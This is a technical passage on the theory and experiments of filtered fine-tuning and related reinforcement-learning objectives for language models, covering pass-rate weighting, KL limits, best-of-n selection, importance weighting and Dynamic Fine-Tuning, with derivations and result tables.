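The first scheme samples each prompt until enough responses pass, the procedure that gives Davis and Recht's exact logarithm. The second favours hard prompts more strongly. Its weight on ∇p is proportional to (1 − p)/p, which is 36 times as large for the hard prompt in the example as for the easy one. The correspondence is loose here because the students were different models from the sampler. Tong and colleagues compared both schemes with ordinary rejection sampling at the same dataset size, about 590,000 examples. The table shows average accuracy over six maths benchmarks.

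| Student model | Ordinary | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

The two weaker students gained three to five points and the two stronger ones gained about one. On GSM8K, Prop2Diff was slightly worse than ordinary sampling for all four. Guaranteeing one response to every hard problem did not help much on MATH, so the gain came from having many responses to hard problems. The method required sampling about 150 million responses in total, equivalent to 160 days on one A100 processor.

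Reinforcement learning can shift samples in the same way during training. MaxRL multiplies the log-pass-rate gradient of a prompt with pass rate p and N samples by 1 − (1 − p)^(N−1), which shrinks it most for hard prompts. To even this out, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, estimate pass rates from earlier passes through the data and choose sample counts that make this factor roughly equal across prompts. Given the same total of twenty samples for the easy and hard prompts above, their formula assigns about two to the easy one and eighteen to the hard one. They then scale down the weight of each response to a heavily sampled prompt, so that the extra samples do not increase its influence a second time. On a 360-million-parameter model trained on grade-school maths, this raised pass@256 by 5.13 percentage points over MaxRL with the same number of samples.

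### Experiments with the logarithmic weighting

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where ordinary supervised training maximizes the average log pass rate exactly and so provides a baseline. They trained a classifier from scratch on ImageNet, treating each guessed label as a sample and a correct guess as a pass. An untrained classifier picks the correct label about once in a thousand guesses. REINFORCE made almost no progress from there, even with very many samples per image, while MaxRL came close to supervised training with 1,024 or more samples per image.

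They then trained a 3-million-parameter transformer to solve mazes, and a small language model, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, to solve GSM8K problems. The table gives results with 128 samples per prompt. RLOO is REINFORCE with a baseline computed from the other samples for the same prompt, so it has the same objective as pooling. PKPO maximizes pass@k for one chosen k, here 16.

| Method | Mazes, pass@1 | Mazes, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
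|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | – | – | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| GRPO | 39.6% | 43.0% | 29.3% | 48.8% |
| PKPO | 74.5% | 77.9% | 30.7% | 75.9% |
| MaxRL | 84.4% | 94.3% | 33.2% | 83.4% |

In a separate maze experiment with larger batches, RLOO with 128 samples per maze did worse than MaxRL with four samples. On GSM8K, the differences were small at pass@1 but very large at pass@1024. RLOO and GRPO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30.

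Tajwar and colleagues trained two larger models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 maths prompts, with 16 samples per prompt. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same coverage. With 4,096 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the AIME 2025 competition, the original 4-billion-parameter model and the GRPO model each solved 23 at least once, while the MaxRL model solved 27.

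All these runs drew fresh samples for every update and lowered the probability of failed responses. Filtered fine-tuning does neither, so the results are good evidence about the weighting but only indirect evidence about training on a fixed dataset.

### Does the weighting matter?

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to the identity, which gives the plain average pass rate. With a single prompt, every increasing h ranks models identically. With many prompts and a sufficiently flexible model, every h has the same optimum, which is to pass every prompt every time. They compare choosing h to choosing between logistic regression and support vector machines, which penalize errors differently but give similar results when data are plentiful. But they accept that h can affect the course of training and expect the best choice to vary by task.

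Real training stops well short of that shared optimum. A model has limited capacity and a limited number of training steps, so progress on one prompt can reduce progress on another, and h determines the relative weight of each. Limited sampling also matters. On ImageNet, REINFORCE and supervised training have the same optimum, but only supervised training came close to it.

This argument supports the claim that the choice of objective matters, but not the stronger claim that the logarithm is the right choice. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) shows how extra weight on hard prompts can lower the average pass rate. The paper analyses pass@k training, which gives a prompt with pass rate p a weight of k(1 − p)^(k−1), but the algebra is the same for any weights that favour hard prompts. For example, suppose a small step on an easy prompt raises its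 own pass rate by 1 unit and lowers a hard prompt's by 0.4, while a step on the hard prompt raises its own by 0.25 and lowers the easy prompt's by 0.4. With equal weights, the pass rates rise by a total of 0.45. With weights of 1.25 on the easy prompt and 6.5 on the hard one, the hard prompt gains 1.13 and the easy prompt loses 1.35, so the average falls. When each prompt is trained alone, a step that improves one objective also improves the other. The objectives conflict only when prompts share parameters and improving the hard ones harms the rest.

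Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, makes the choice adjustable through a parameter γ. Each prompt is weighted by p^(−γ), so γ = 0 gives the average pass rate, γ = 1 gives the average log pass rate, and a larger γ favours hard prompts even more. Zheng derives an unbiased estimator for a finite-sample version of each objective. If K of N samples pass, the estimator multiplies the average gradient of the accepted responses by a factor that depends on γ and K. The factor is K/N at γ = 0 and always 1 at γ = 1. At γ = 2, with ten samples, it is 1.2 for a prompt with eight passes and 5.5 for a prompt with one, so the largest factors multiply averages of very few responses, which are the noisiest.

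Zheng also argues that a fair comparison should hold the size of the parameter change fixed, because a larger γ produces larger updates and can look better for that reason alone. The best γ then depends on the evaluation metric, how easily each prompt's pass rate moves, and the noise. *RL2ML* supports this with theory and stylized curves, not with language-model experiments. If the metric is the average pass rate, γ = 0 is always best by Zheng's criterion for one small step, because it follows the metric's own gradient, the direction of fastest improvement. If the easy and hard prompts are equally responsive and do not interfere with each other, averaging within prompts produces a 17% smaller gain in average pass rate than pooling does for the same small parameter change.

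Tajwar and colleagues found that MaxRL ended up ahead of RLOO on pass@1, which RLOO maximizes directly, and ahead of PKPO on pass@16, which PKPO targets. The advantage must come from something that a one-step analysis leaves out. One likely reason is that MaxRL kept producing at least one correct response on more of the training prompts, so more of them continued to supply a signal. The slow start on GSM8K fits this explanation. It also suggests that a developer who runs only one or two short rounds of filtered fine-tuning may see little of the benefit.

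The benefit does not appear everywhere. In *ANCORA*, Yang (2026) used MaxRL's normalization to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write formally verified programs. This normalization gives a single success in eight attempts eight times the weight it would have in REINFORCE. In early exploratory runs, which were not a controlled comparison, Yang saw no large or consistent difference in final performance between MaxRL's normalization and GRPO's.

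## The built-in limit on how far one round moves the model

A prompt's pass rate also limits how far one exact round can move the model on that prompt. If the old model passes with probability p, the target policy lies log(1/p) nats away from it, and no response becomes more than 1/p times as likely as before. The developer doesn't need to add a penalty or choose a setting to get this limit, because every training example comes from the old model. But each round has its own limit, measured from the model the previous round produced.

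### The closest policy that always passes

The lower bound from the EM derivation already contains the limit. With the model held at π_old, the bound is

F(q) = E_q[ log R(y) ] − KL(q ‖ π_old)

and the target distribution is the q that maximizes it. The E-step therefore trades log-reward against distance from the old policy, at a fixed price of one unit per nat. With a yes-or-no filter, log R is 0 for a pass and minus infinity for a failure. Being close to the old policy cannot make up for a failure, so q must always pass, and only the KL divergence remains to minimize. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, state this as a lemma: of all distributions that always pass, rejection sampling produces the one with the smallest KL(q ‖ π_old).

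A short calculation shows why. Let m be any policy that always passes. On accepted responses π_old(y) = p · q(y), so

KL(m ‖ π_old) = log(1/p) + KL(m ‖ q)

The second term is zero only if m equals q. In the four-answer example, a model that always answers A is 1.20 nats from the starting model. Of these, 0.92 come from always passing, and the other 0.29 come from dropping B and C.

The distance from π_old to q depends only on the pass rate, because q/π_old is 1/p for every accepted response and 0 for every rejected one. The KL divergence is the average of log(1/p) under q, which is log(1/p). The chi-squared divergence is the average squared deviation of the ratio from 1 under the old policy:

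χ²(q ‖ π_old) = Σ_y π_old(y) ( q(y)/π_old(y) − 1 )² = p (1/p − 1)² + (1 − p) = 1/p − 1

| Pass rate | KL(q ‖ π_old), nats | Chi-squared divergence | Largest growth of any response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 1.25 times |
| 0.40 (the example) | 0.92 | 1.5 | 2.5 times |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 9 | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 99 | 100 times |

The last column also applies to groups of responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 has some unwanted trait. At a pass rate of 0.40, an exact round can raise that to at most 2.5 in 1,000, even if the filter accepts every response with the trait. At a pass rate of 0.01, it could reach 100 in 1,000. The limit is therefore looser on harder prompts, which have lower pass rates.

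The limit does not cover prompts outside the training set, where changes depend on how the network generalizes. Shenfeld and colleagues studied these changes by measuring forgetting, the loss of old skills after training on a new task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions in four ways. GRPO and a variant that trained only on correct answers both used the model's own fresh samples. The other two methods used answers from outside sources, one with negative examples and one without. The two methods that used the model's own samples reached the same accuracy with much smaller KL divergence from the original model and kept more of its old skills. Whether a method used negative examples made little difference.

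A toy experiment in the same paper comes closer to an exact round. A small network labelled digit images as even or odd, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image. The researchers computed the always-correct labelling closest to the network's own predictions. By the paper's lemma, this labelling is the network's predictions conditioned on being correct. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

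The lemma does not fully explain these results. The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π_0 ‖ π_θ), but filtering minimizes the KL in the opposite order. For the exact target, KL(π_0 ‖ π_θ) is infinite whenever any answer fails. The two orders predicted forgetting almost equally well in the toy experiment (R² of 0.96 and 0.93), so the mismatch may matter little in practice. The variant with only correct answers also drew new samples at every step, unlike ordinary filtered fine-tuning.

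### Exponential weights and the explicit penalty

Many developers add a KL penalty openly. They maximize

E_π[ r(y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_0)

where r is a reward and β sets the price of a nat. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, prove that the best policy is

π*(y) = π_0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof substitutes π* into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π*. So one exact round with the exponential weights from robotics solves the KL-penalized problem.

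The table shows how the target moves as the penalty shrinks in the four-answer example, where the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

| β | Pass rate of the target | KL from the starting model, nats | Growth of each accepted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.1 times |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 2.5 times |
| towards 0 (the filter) | 1 | 0.92 | 2.5 times |

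*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) gives the general form of the last row, in which the penalized target becomes π_0 conditioned on passing as β goes to zero. A developer can get one of the softer targets with a randomized filter that accepts each response with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. For β = 1 in the example, this filter keeps every pass and 37% of the failures.

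Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. A yes-or-no filter provides the least detailed kind of evidence, because it only rules responses out. On this view, the penalty stops a language model from collapsing onto a single highest-scoring text. They argue that this collapse would be bad even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

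That last claim is disputable. If variety is valuable, one could add it to the reward, and if a problem has one best answer, there may be nothing wrong with always giving it. The case for the prior is stronger when the reward is imperfect, because the original model then supplies information that the reward lacks. How much this helps depends on the prior, and in the four-answer example the prior does not remove the shortcut.

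The Bayesian interpretation also distinguishes choosing a bad target from approximating a good one poorly. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), the target is the filtered base model, and the divergence used to fit it is a separate choice. The limits in this part of the theory apply only to the target, so a fitted model can exceed them.

### Best-of-n and other selection rules

RAFT keeps the best of K responses, so no fixed pass rate exists from which to calculate a limit. For best-of-n selection in general, papers often give the divergence from the original model as log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive this, suppose that no two responses tie, and describe each response by its quantile u, the fraction of the model's responses that score no higher. A single sample has a uniformly distributed u, while the best of n has density n u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

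KL = log n + (n − 1) E[ log u ] = log n − (n − 1)/n

since the average of log u is −1/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that the formula is an upper bound, and that the true value can be far lower. Their counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, one good and one bad. The divergence then never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit. The four-answer example behaves the same way if a random choice settles ties:

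| n | Formula, nats | Actual KL with a pass rate of 0.40, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.91 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.92 |

Once a batch almost always contains a passing response, the divergence settles at log(1/p), and drawing more samples does not increase it. Beirami and colleagues find that the formula is accurate when each response is very unlikely and n is small enough that repeats are rare. Long texts with finely graded scores from a reward model meet those conditions.

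Best-of-n moves the target less than a cutoff that keeps the same share of samples. Accepting exactly the top quarter of responses moves the target by log 4, or 1.39 nats, with a chi-squared divergence of 3. Best-of-4 also keeps one response in four, but moves the target by at most 0.64 nats. A bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) implies that its chi-squared divergence is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or 1.29 for n = 4. The shift is smaller because best-of-4 sometimes keeps a mediocre response when the other three are worse. Under both rules, no response can become more than four times as likely.

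*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) covers all such rules with one result, under the name GRAFT. Let a(y) be the probability that the selection procedure keeps y, averaged over the other samples in the batch. The kept responses have a distribution proportional to π_0(y) · a(y), which is the KL-penalized optimum for the reshaped reward β log a(y). For best-of-n without ties, a(y) is u^(n−1), so the reshaped reward is (n − 1) log u for β = 1, and a larger n acts like a smaller penalty. Anil and colleagues developed the result for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The KL divergence between two such models is intractable, but selection regularizes the target without computing that divergence.

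The equivalence alone is a weak reason to use a selection rule, because any distribution that gives no probability to responses outside the old model's support is the KL-penalized optimum for some reward. That reward is β times the logarithm of the distribution's ratio to the old model. Whether a selection rule is sensible therefore depends on which responses its reshaped reward scores highly. If the chance of acceptance depends only on a response's score and rank, and rises with them, the reshaped reward ranks responses in the same order as the original reward.

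The 1/p limit requires every passing response to have the same chance of selection, and deduplication breaks this condition. Suppose a developer draws ten samples for the example prompt and keeps one response of each accepted kind that appears. A response of kind A usually has duplicates in the batch and is kept 32% of the time, while one of kind C is kept 84% of the time. Over many batches, A, B and C make up 55%, 26% and 19% of the kept data, compared with 75%, 15% and 10% without deduplication. The target is now 1.01 nats from the starting model instead of 0.92, and the shortcut's share is 4.7 times what it was in the starting model, above the limit of 2.5 under plain filtering.

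### A trust region that nobody has to set

So far, each response has counted as a single choice. Russo analyses the choices inside it. For a language model, a state s is the text so far and an action a is the next token. Let V(s) be the old model's probability of eventual success from s, and Q(s, a) the same probability once it has chosen a. By Bayes' rule, the policy that imitates successes picks tokens with probability

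π₊(a | s) = π_0(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s)

A token that doubles the chance of success becomes twice as likely. Russo defines the "action-influence" at s as the variance of Q(s, a) over the old model's choice of token, divided by V(s)². It is zero if the choice makes no difference to the outcome, or if the old model always makes the same choice. Three quantities then coincide at every state:

( E_{a∼π₊}[ Q(s, a) ] − V(s) ) / V(s) = χ²( π₊ ‖ π_0 ) = action-influence

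The left-hand side is the relative advantage, the proportional gain in success from choosing this one token with the new policy and then continuing with the old one. The equality follows from the formula for π₊. If v = (Q − V)/V is the proportional change in success that a token brings, then π₊/π_0 − 1 is also v, and all three quantities equal the average of v² under the old policy. Treating the whole response as one action with a consistent filter gives the same number as before. Raising the pass rate from 0.40 to 1 is a relative gain of 1.5, which equals the chi-squared divergence.

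The same algebra shows that π₊ solves a trust-region problem. Trust-region methods such as TRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, maximize predicted improvement within a set distance of the old policy. For any candidate π, let u = π/π_0 − 1. Its relative advantage is the average of u·v, and its chi-squared divergence is the average of u². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of u·v is at most the square root of the product of the averages of u² and v². If the average of u² is capped at the action-influence, the average of u·v can be at most the action-influence too, and u = v reaches that maximum. Russo extends this from one state to all of them, weighting each by how often successful responses pass through it. Imitating successes exactly therefore gives the largest predicted improvement within a distance determined by the data.

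A two-armed bandit, a choice between two options with random payoffs, shows how small the radius can be. Option 1 succeeds 49.5% of the time and option 2 succeeds 50.5% of the time. The old policy picks each option half the time, so its success rate is 0.5. Option 1 accounts for 49.5% of those successes and option 2 for 50.5%, and these shares become the new policy's probabilities. The new success rate is 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005. Always choosing option 2 would give 0.505, so the round closes 1% of the gap. Relative gain, chi-squared divergence and action-influence are all 0.0001. Option 2 would need 230 exact rounds to reach a share of 99%.

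This limit is much less severe for language models with a consistent filter, because every complete response passes after one exact round. The bandit example applies when chance affects whether a response passes, for example because an agent's environment is unpredictable. It also applies to individual decisions within a response. If two ways of starting a proof succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, imitation barely changes how often the model chooses each one, and nearly all of the improvement comes from later tokens.

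A chi-squared constraint is much stricter than a KL constraint about rare actions. If a token has probability 1 in 10,000 and the policy can move by a divergence of 1, a constraint on KL(π ‖ π_0) lets the token's probability rise to about 16%, while a constraint on χ²(π ‖ π_0) stops it at about 1%. TRPO constrains KL(π_0 ‖ π), which mainly penalizes a policy for dropping actions it used to take, whereas the chi-squared constraint permits dropping them.

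Russo calls the procedure conservative and says that when it fails, it barely changes the policy. "Conservative" here means that the policy never moves further than the improvement justifies, which can still be a long way. At a pass rate of 0.01, for example, the radius for the whole response is 99. The guarantee also holds only when imitation is exact and the success criterion is the one the developer cares about. Russo shows that applying a threshold to a graded reward can move the policy further but in the wrong direction.

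The identity suggests a way to estimate the first-order relative improvement without fresh samples or labels. A developer can run the old and new models over held-out successful responses, compute the chi-squared divergence between their next-token distributions at each position, and add up the results. The calculation needs both full distributions because using only the token that appears in the text would bias the estimate. Russo leaves open how well this works in real training. A model that has memorized its training examples could show a large movement without a matching gain.

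### Why the anchor slides

Every limit above measures distance from the model that produced the samples. In a second round, that is the output of the first. With exponential weights the effect is easy to calculate. Each exact round multiplies the current policy by exp(r/β), so after k rounds

π_k(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp( k r(y)/β )

This is the optimum for a penalty of β/k relative to the original model. Five rounds at β = 1 produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.2. In the four-answer example, the pass rate is 0.64 after one round at β = 1 and 0.99 after five. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) describes this accumulation for language models trained by repeated weighted fine-tuning. Dai and Du write that a KL penalty towards the previous policy "regularizes the optimization path rather than the solution".

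*When Anchors Shift the Target* (2026) shows that replacing the reference π_0 with π_1 in a KL-penalized objective is the same as keeping π_0 and adding β log(π_1/π_0) to the reward. After one exact round, this added term equals r plus a constant. The second round therefore optimizes 2r relative to the original model, even though the developer has not changed the reward.

Repeated best-of-n also moves the policy further from π_0 each round. If rewards never tie, imitating the best of 4 and then repeating the process twice gives the best of 64. Each round moves the policy 0.64 nats from the one before, but the total distance from π_0 is 3.17 nats, more than three times 0.64, because KL divergences do not simply add across rounds. A consistent yes-or-no filter stops moving the policy after one exact round, because every sample from its target already passes. The total then stays at log(1/p).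 The policy can keep moving if the filter is noisy or the cutoff rises between rounds, and an inexact fit can also move it further.

Several common practices look as if they hold the anchor in place, but only some do.

- Restarting from the original weights, as ReST-EM does, changes where optimization begins. The training data still come from the latest model, so the target is still that model's successes. With an exact fit, the starting weights make no difference at all.
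- Early stopping leaves the model short of the target, at a distance that depends on the learning rate and number of steps. Nothing ensures that it stops at the policy with the smallest KL divergence for its pass rate. The partly trained model from the EM example passes 56% of the time and is 0.07 nats from the start, while the exponential target with the same pass rate is 0.05 nats away.
- Sampling from π_0 in every round does fix the anchor. It also gives up the benefit of a better sampler, so extra rounds only supply more data for the same target.
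- An explicit penalty on KL(π_θ ‖ π_0), like RAFT's optional one, changes the objective itself and keeps its force however many rounds follow.

The last option can work alongside the sliding limit. Suppose each round maximizes expected reward minus two penalties: β times the KL divergence from the previous policy, and λ times the KL divergence from π_0. The rounds then converge to a policy proportional to π_0(y) exp(r(y)/λ), whatever the value of β. With β = λ = 1, the factor multiplying r in the exponent rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and on towards 1, and the pass rate in the example never exceeds 0.64. Without the penalty for diverging from π_0, the pass rate would approach 1.

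*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) combines penalties in this way for image generators. It attributes part of the risk of reward hacking, in which images score well while their quality declines, to the moving reference drifting away from the pretrained model. A penalty towards the fixed pretrained model counters this drift, but a large one also slows learning.

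## Fitting the accepted samples: what one round of training does

The 1/p limit on how much any response's probability can grow applies to the target q, which a trained network only approximates. Maximum likelihood minimizes the mode-covering divergence, KL(q ‖ π_θ). KL-penalized reinforcement learning minimizes the mode-seeking divergence, KL(π_θ ‖ π*), where π* is its exponentially weighted target. Matching the target exactly minimizes either divergence, so the direction matters when the model isn't flexible enough to do that.

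### Averaging two successes into a failure

Suppose a robot's policy outputs a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the filter accepts any number within 0.5 of −2 or +2. About 24.2% of the samples pass, and they form two clusters. If the new policy must also be a normal distribution, maximum likelihood matches the mean and variance of the accepted samples, which gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.98. The new distribution peaks at 0, which the filter rejects, so a robot that always performs its mean action always fails. The new pass rate is again 24.2%, so the guarantee against a decline holds, but the round has brought no improvement.

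KL-penalized reinforcement learning handles this case well. With β = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for a pass, the best normal distribution covers only one of the two clusters. Its mean is close to +2 (or −2, which is equally good), its standard deviation is about 0.2, and 99% of its samples pass.

Gerhard Neumann identified the problem in robotics in *Variational Inference for Policy Search in Changing Situations* (2011). Fitting a policy in the usual direction trains it to reproduce every rewarded experience without properly accounting for the bad ones, while fitting it in the reverse direction trains it to avoid bad outcomes. Neumann used the reverse direction to teach two- and four-link robots to keep their balance when pushed.

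Language models mostly escape this kind of averaging because they choose among discrete tokens. A model can start with each of two methods half the time and then continue with the one it picked. A similar failure can still occur if the model doesn't connect a later choice to an earlier one. Suppose two correct solutions each have two halves, and the model chooses the second half without regard to the first. Half of its solutions then combine parts that do not fit together. Transformers can attend to every earlier token, so this happens only if the dependence is hard to learn or the model lacks information it needs. STaR's hints could leave the model without that information. The sampler was given the correct answer while writing its rationale, but the trained model is not, so it may learn to make confident leaps where the sampler relied on the answer.

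A more common obstacle is that q is difficult to compute. Its token probabilities depend on the chance of success after each token. On a hard maths problem, estimating that chance requires working out which steps lead to the right answer, which is most of the work of solving the problem. A model that fits q poorly is therefore more likely to repeat some of its old mistakes than to blend two good methods.

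The covering direction does affect language models. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared token probabilities on the training text before and after ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning mainly raised the probabilities of the least likely tokens, and the share of tokens with the highest probability barely grew.

### One gradient step and many

By a lemma of Russo, the first gradient step on accepted samples follows the REINFORCE direction, divided by the pass rate:

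−∇L(θ) = ∇J(θ) / J(π_0), at θ = θ_0

At a pass rate of 0.40, the fine-tuning gradient is 2.5 times as long as the policy gradient, and at 0.10 it is ten times as long. Changing the learning rate can cancel this factor.

The two methods differ from the second step on, because fine-tuning keeps fitting the old model's successful responses. The table shows the difference for a model with one adjustable score (a logit) for each kind of response in the four-answer example. Fine-tuning changes each score in proportion to q(y) − π_θ(y), and the policy gradient changes it in proportion to π_θ(y)(R(y) − J).

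| Current probabilities of A, B, C, D | Fine-tuning | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.06, 0.04, 0.60 (start) | +0.45, +0.09, +0.06, −0.60 | +0.18, +0.04, +0.02, −0.24 |
| 0.70, 0.05, 0.05, 0.20 | +0.05, +0.10, +0.05, −0.20 | +0.14, +0.01, +0.01, −0.16 |
| 0.97, 0.02, 0.01, 0 | −0.22, +0.13, +0.09, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first row, the changes from fine-tuning and the policy gradient are proportional. In the second, fine-tuning raises the rare method B the most, while the policy gradient mostly raises A. In the third, the model already passes every time, so the policy gradient is zero, but fine-tuning lowers the score of a correct answer to restore the old proportions.

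Russo argues that the later steps are ordinary supervised steps towards a target defined by the old samples, so they should not count as policy gradients computed from stale data. Generating and checking responses often takes far more resources than extra training on those already collected, so it makes sense to take many steps.

Stopping short of the target has a measurable cost. Let ε be the amount by which the fitted model's average loss on fresh accepted responses exceeds that of q, in nats per response. For a language model, Russo proves that the pass rate differs from the exact round's by at most √(ε/2). With a consistent filter a sharper result follows from the EM identity, because KL(q ‖ π_θ) is never smaller than the logarithm of one over the new pass rate:

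J(θ) ≥ e^(−ε)

An excess loss of 0.1 nats therefore guarantees a pass rate of at least 90%. Over a 500-token solution, that is 0.0002 nats per token, which is demanding. For agents in unpredictable environments, Russo's bound has an extra factor under the square root, because successful runs contain lucky events that imitation cannot reproduce.

### Importance-weighted fine-tuning

The lower bound that fine-tuning maximizes loosens as the model moves away from the sampler. Qin and Springenberg try to keep it tight with importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning (iw-SFT), which weights each accepted response by

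w(y) = π_lag(y) / π_0(y)

where π_lag is a recent copy of the model in training. If the copy is up to date, the weighted gradient on the old samples is exactly the policy gradient.

In the two-action example with a noisy reward, ordinary fine-tuning on one batch of samples stops at odds of 2:1 in favour of the better action. Importance weights multiply the odds in the training data by this ratio. If the model fits the data fully before each update of the weights, the odds go from 2:1 to 4:1 to 8:1, and the policy converges on the better action with a single batch, where ordinary fine-tuning would need many rounds of sampling.

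A consistent filter removes this advantage. In the four-answer example, a full fit multiplies the probability of every accepted response by 2.5, so all the weights are equal and the target does not change. Any benefit on maths problems with a reliable answer checker must therefore come from incomplete training or a limited number of samples.

The weights can also become enormous. If each token of a 500-token response becomes 5% more likely, the weight of the response is about 39 billion. Qin and Springenberg clip and shrink the weights to prevent this, so in practice the weights only partly correct the gradient.

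The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 1,000 curated reasoning traces and compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Most of the baseline scores came from earlier work. "Budget forcing" makes a model reason for longer by inserting the word "Wait".

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 56.7% | 94.4% | 60.6% |
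| The same, with budget forcing | 56.7% | 95.4% | 63.6% |
| iw-SFT | 66.7% | 94.8% | 64.1% |

AIME has 30 problems, so the ten-point gain is three problems. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 science questions, the gain is seven questions over ordinary fine-tuning and one over budget forcing.

The experiment is also a loose test of the theory. The traces came from an outside model, identified as Gemini Flash, whose probabilities Qin and Springenberg could not compute, so they used the student's starting model as π_0. The importance weights therefore measured how far the student had moved from its starting point, and the bound no longer applied to the distribution that had produced the data. They followed the theory more closely on seven simulated control tasks, where they first fitted a reference policy to all the data. Compared with fine-tuning on the same quality-graded data, importance weighting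 clearly improved one task, walking, from 66.2 to 75.8, and the others changed by less than three points.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu and colleagues criticize ordinary fine-tuning for a different reason. The gradient of log π_θ(y) is the gradient of π_θ(y) divided by π_θ(y), so fine-tuning on one demonstration is equivalent to a policy gradient with a reward of 1/π_θ(y) for that demonstration. A response with a probability of one in a thousand gets a reward of 1,000. They argue that such rewards make training unstable and encourage memorization. Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), changes one line of code. It multiplies the loss on each token by the model's current probability for that token and treats the multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient.

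This complaint has less force for filtered fine-tuning than for training on other people's answers. A response with probability 0.001 has a 1/π factor of 1,000, but the model samples it only about once in a thousand draws, so the two cancel on average. This is why the first step in Russo's lemma is a policy gradient with no correction. The factor can still cause trouble when there are few samples. *InfoSFT* (2026) points out that a correct response can be rare among all the valid ones, so pushing every observed response towards probability one risks overfitting to individual samples.

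DFT also changes the training objective. Wu and colleagues show that its gradient is the gradient of the probability, not the log probability. On accepted samples the objective becomes Σ_y q(y) π_θ(y), which is largest when the policy puts all its probability on the most common accepted response. The table shows the best policy under several objectives for the four-answer example, with each response treated as one choice. The last two objectives add a penalty of 0.05 · KL(π_0 ‖ π_θ).

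| Objective | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 |
| DFT | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with penalty | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| DFT with penalty | 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.04 |

DFT removes the shortcut C here, but only because C is rare. If C were the most common way to pass, DFT would train the model to use it every time. In practice, people apply DFT to individual tokens, so its optimum picks the most common accepted token at each position.

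Measurements match this prediction. Wu and colleagues found that DFT moved some tokens towards the highest probabilities and others towards the lowest. Many of the lowest-probability tokens were punctuation and connecting words such as "let" and "the". *PriFT* (2026) tracked the tokens of one example during training and described a feedback loop, in which tokens that the model favours early receive larger updates and soon approach probability one, while many others stay near zero.

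In the most relevant experiment, Wu and colleagues drew four responses from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to each of 100,000 maths questions and kept about 140,000 correct ones to fine-tune the same model. Its average accuracy over five benchmarks was 15.9% before fine-tuning, 24.0% after ordinary filtered fine-tuning and 35.4% after DFT on the same kind of data. GRPO, which used fresh samples throughout training, reached 32.0%.

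The explanation is uncertain for two reasons. First, the derivation calls for weighting a whole response by its probability, but this did not work. On human-style solutions from the NuminaMath dataset, the model scored 15.8% with whole-response weights, against 31.6% with token weights. A 500-token response with an average token probability of 0.9 has a probability of around 10⁻²³, so weighting by it leaves almost nothing to learn from. Second, the token weights that do work are an approximation, and the derivation does not predict how they behave.

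The evaluation may also favour DFT. Wu and colleagues sampled every answer at a temperature of 1.0, so a model could improve its score by becoming more deterministic without learning any new mathematics. This effect can be large, since Chaudhry's untrained model scored about 25 points higher without random sampling than with it. Accuracy at a single temperature therefore cannot distinguish the effect of DFT's sharpening from new ability.

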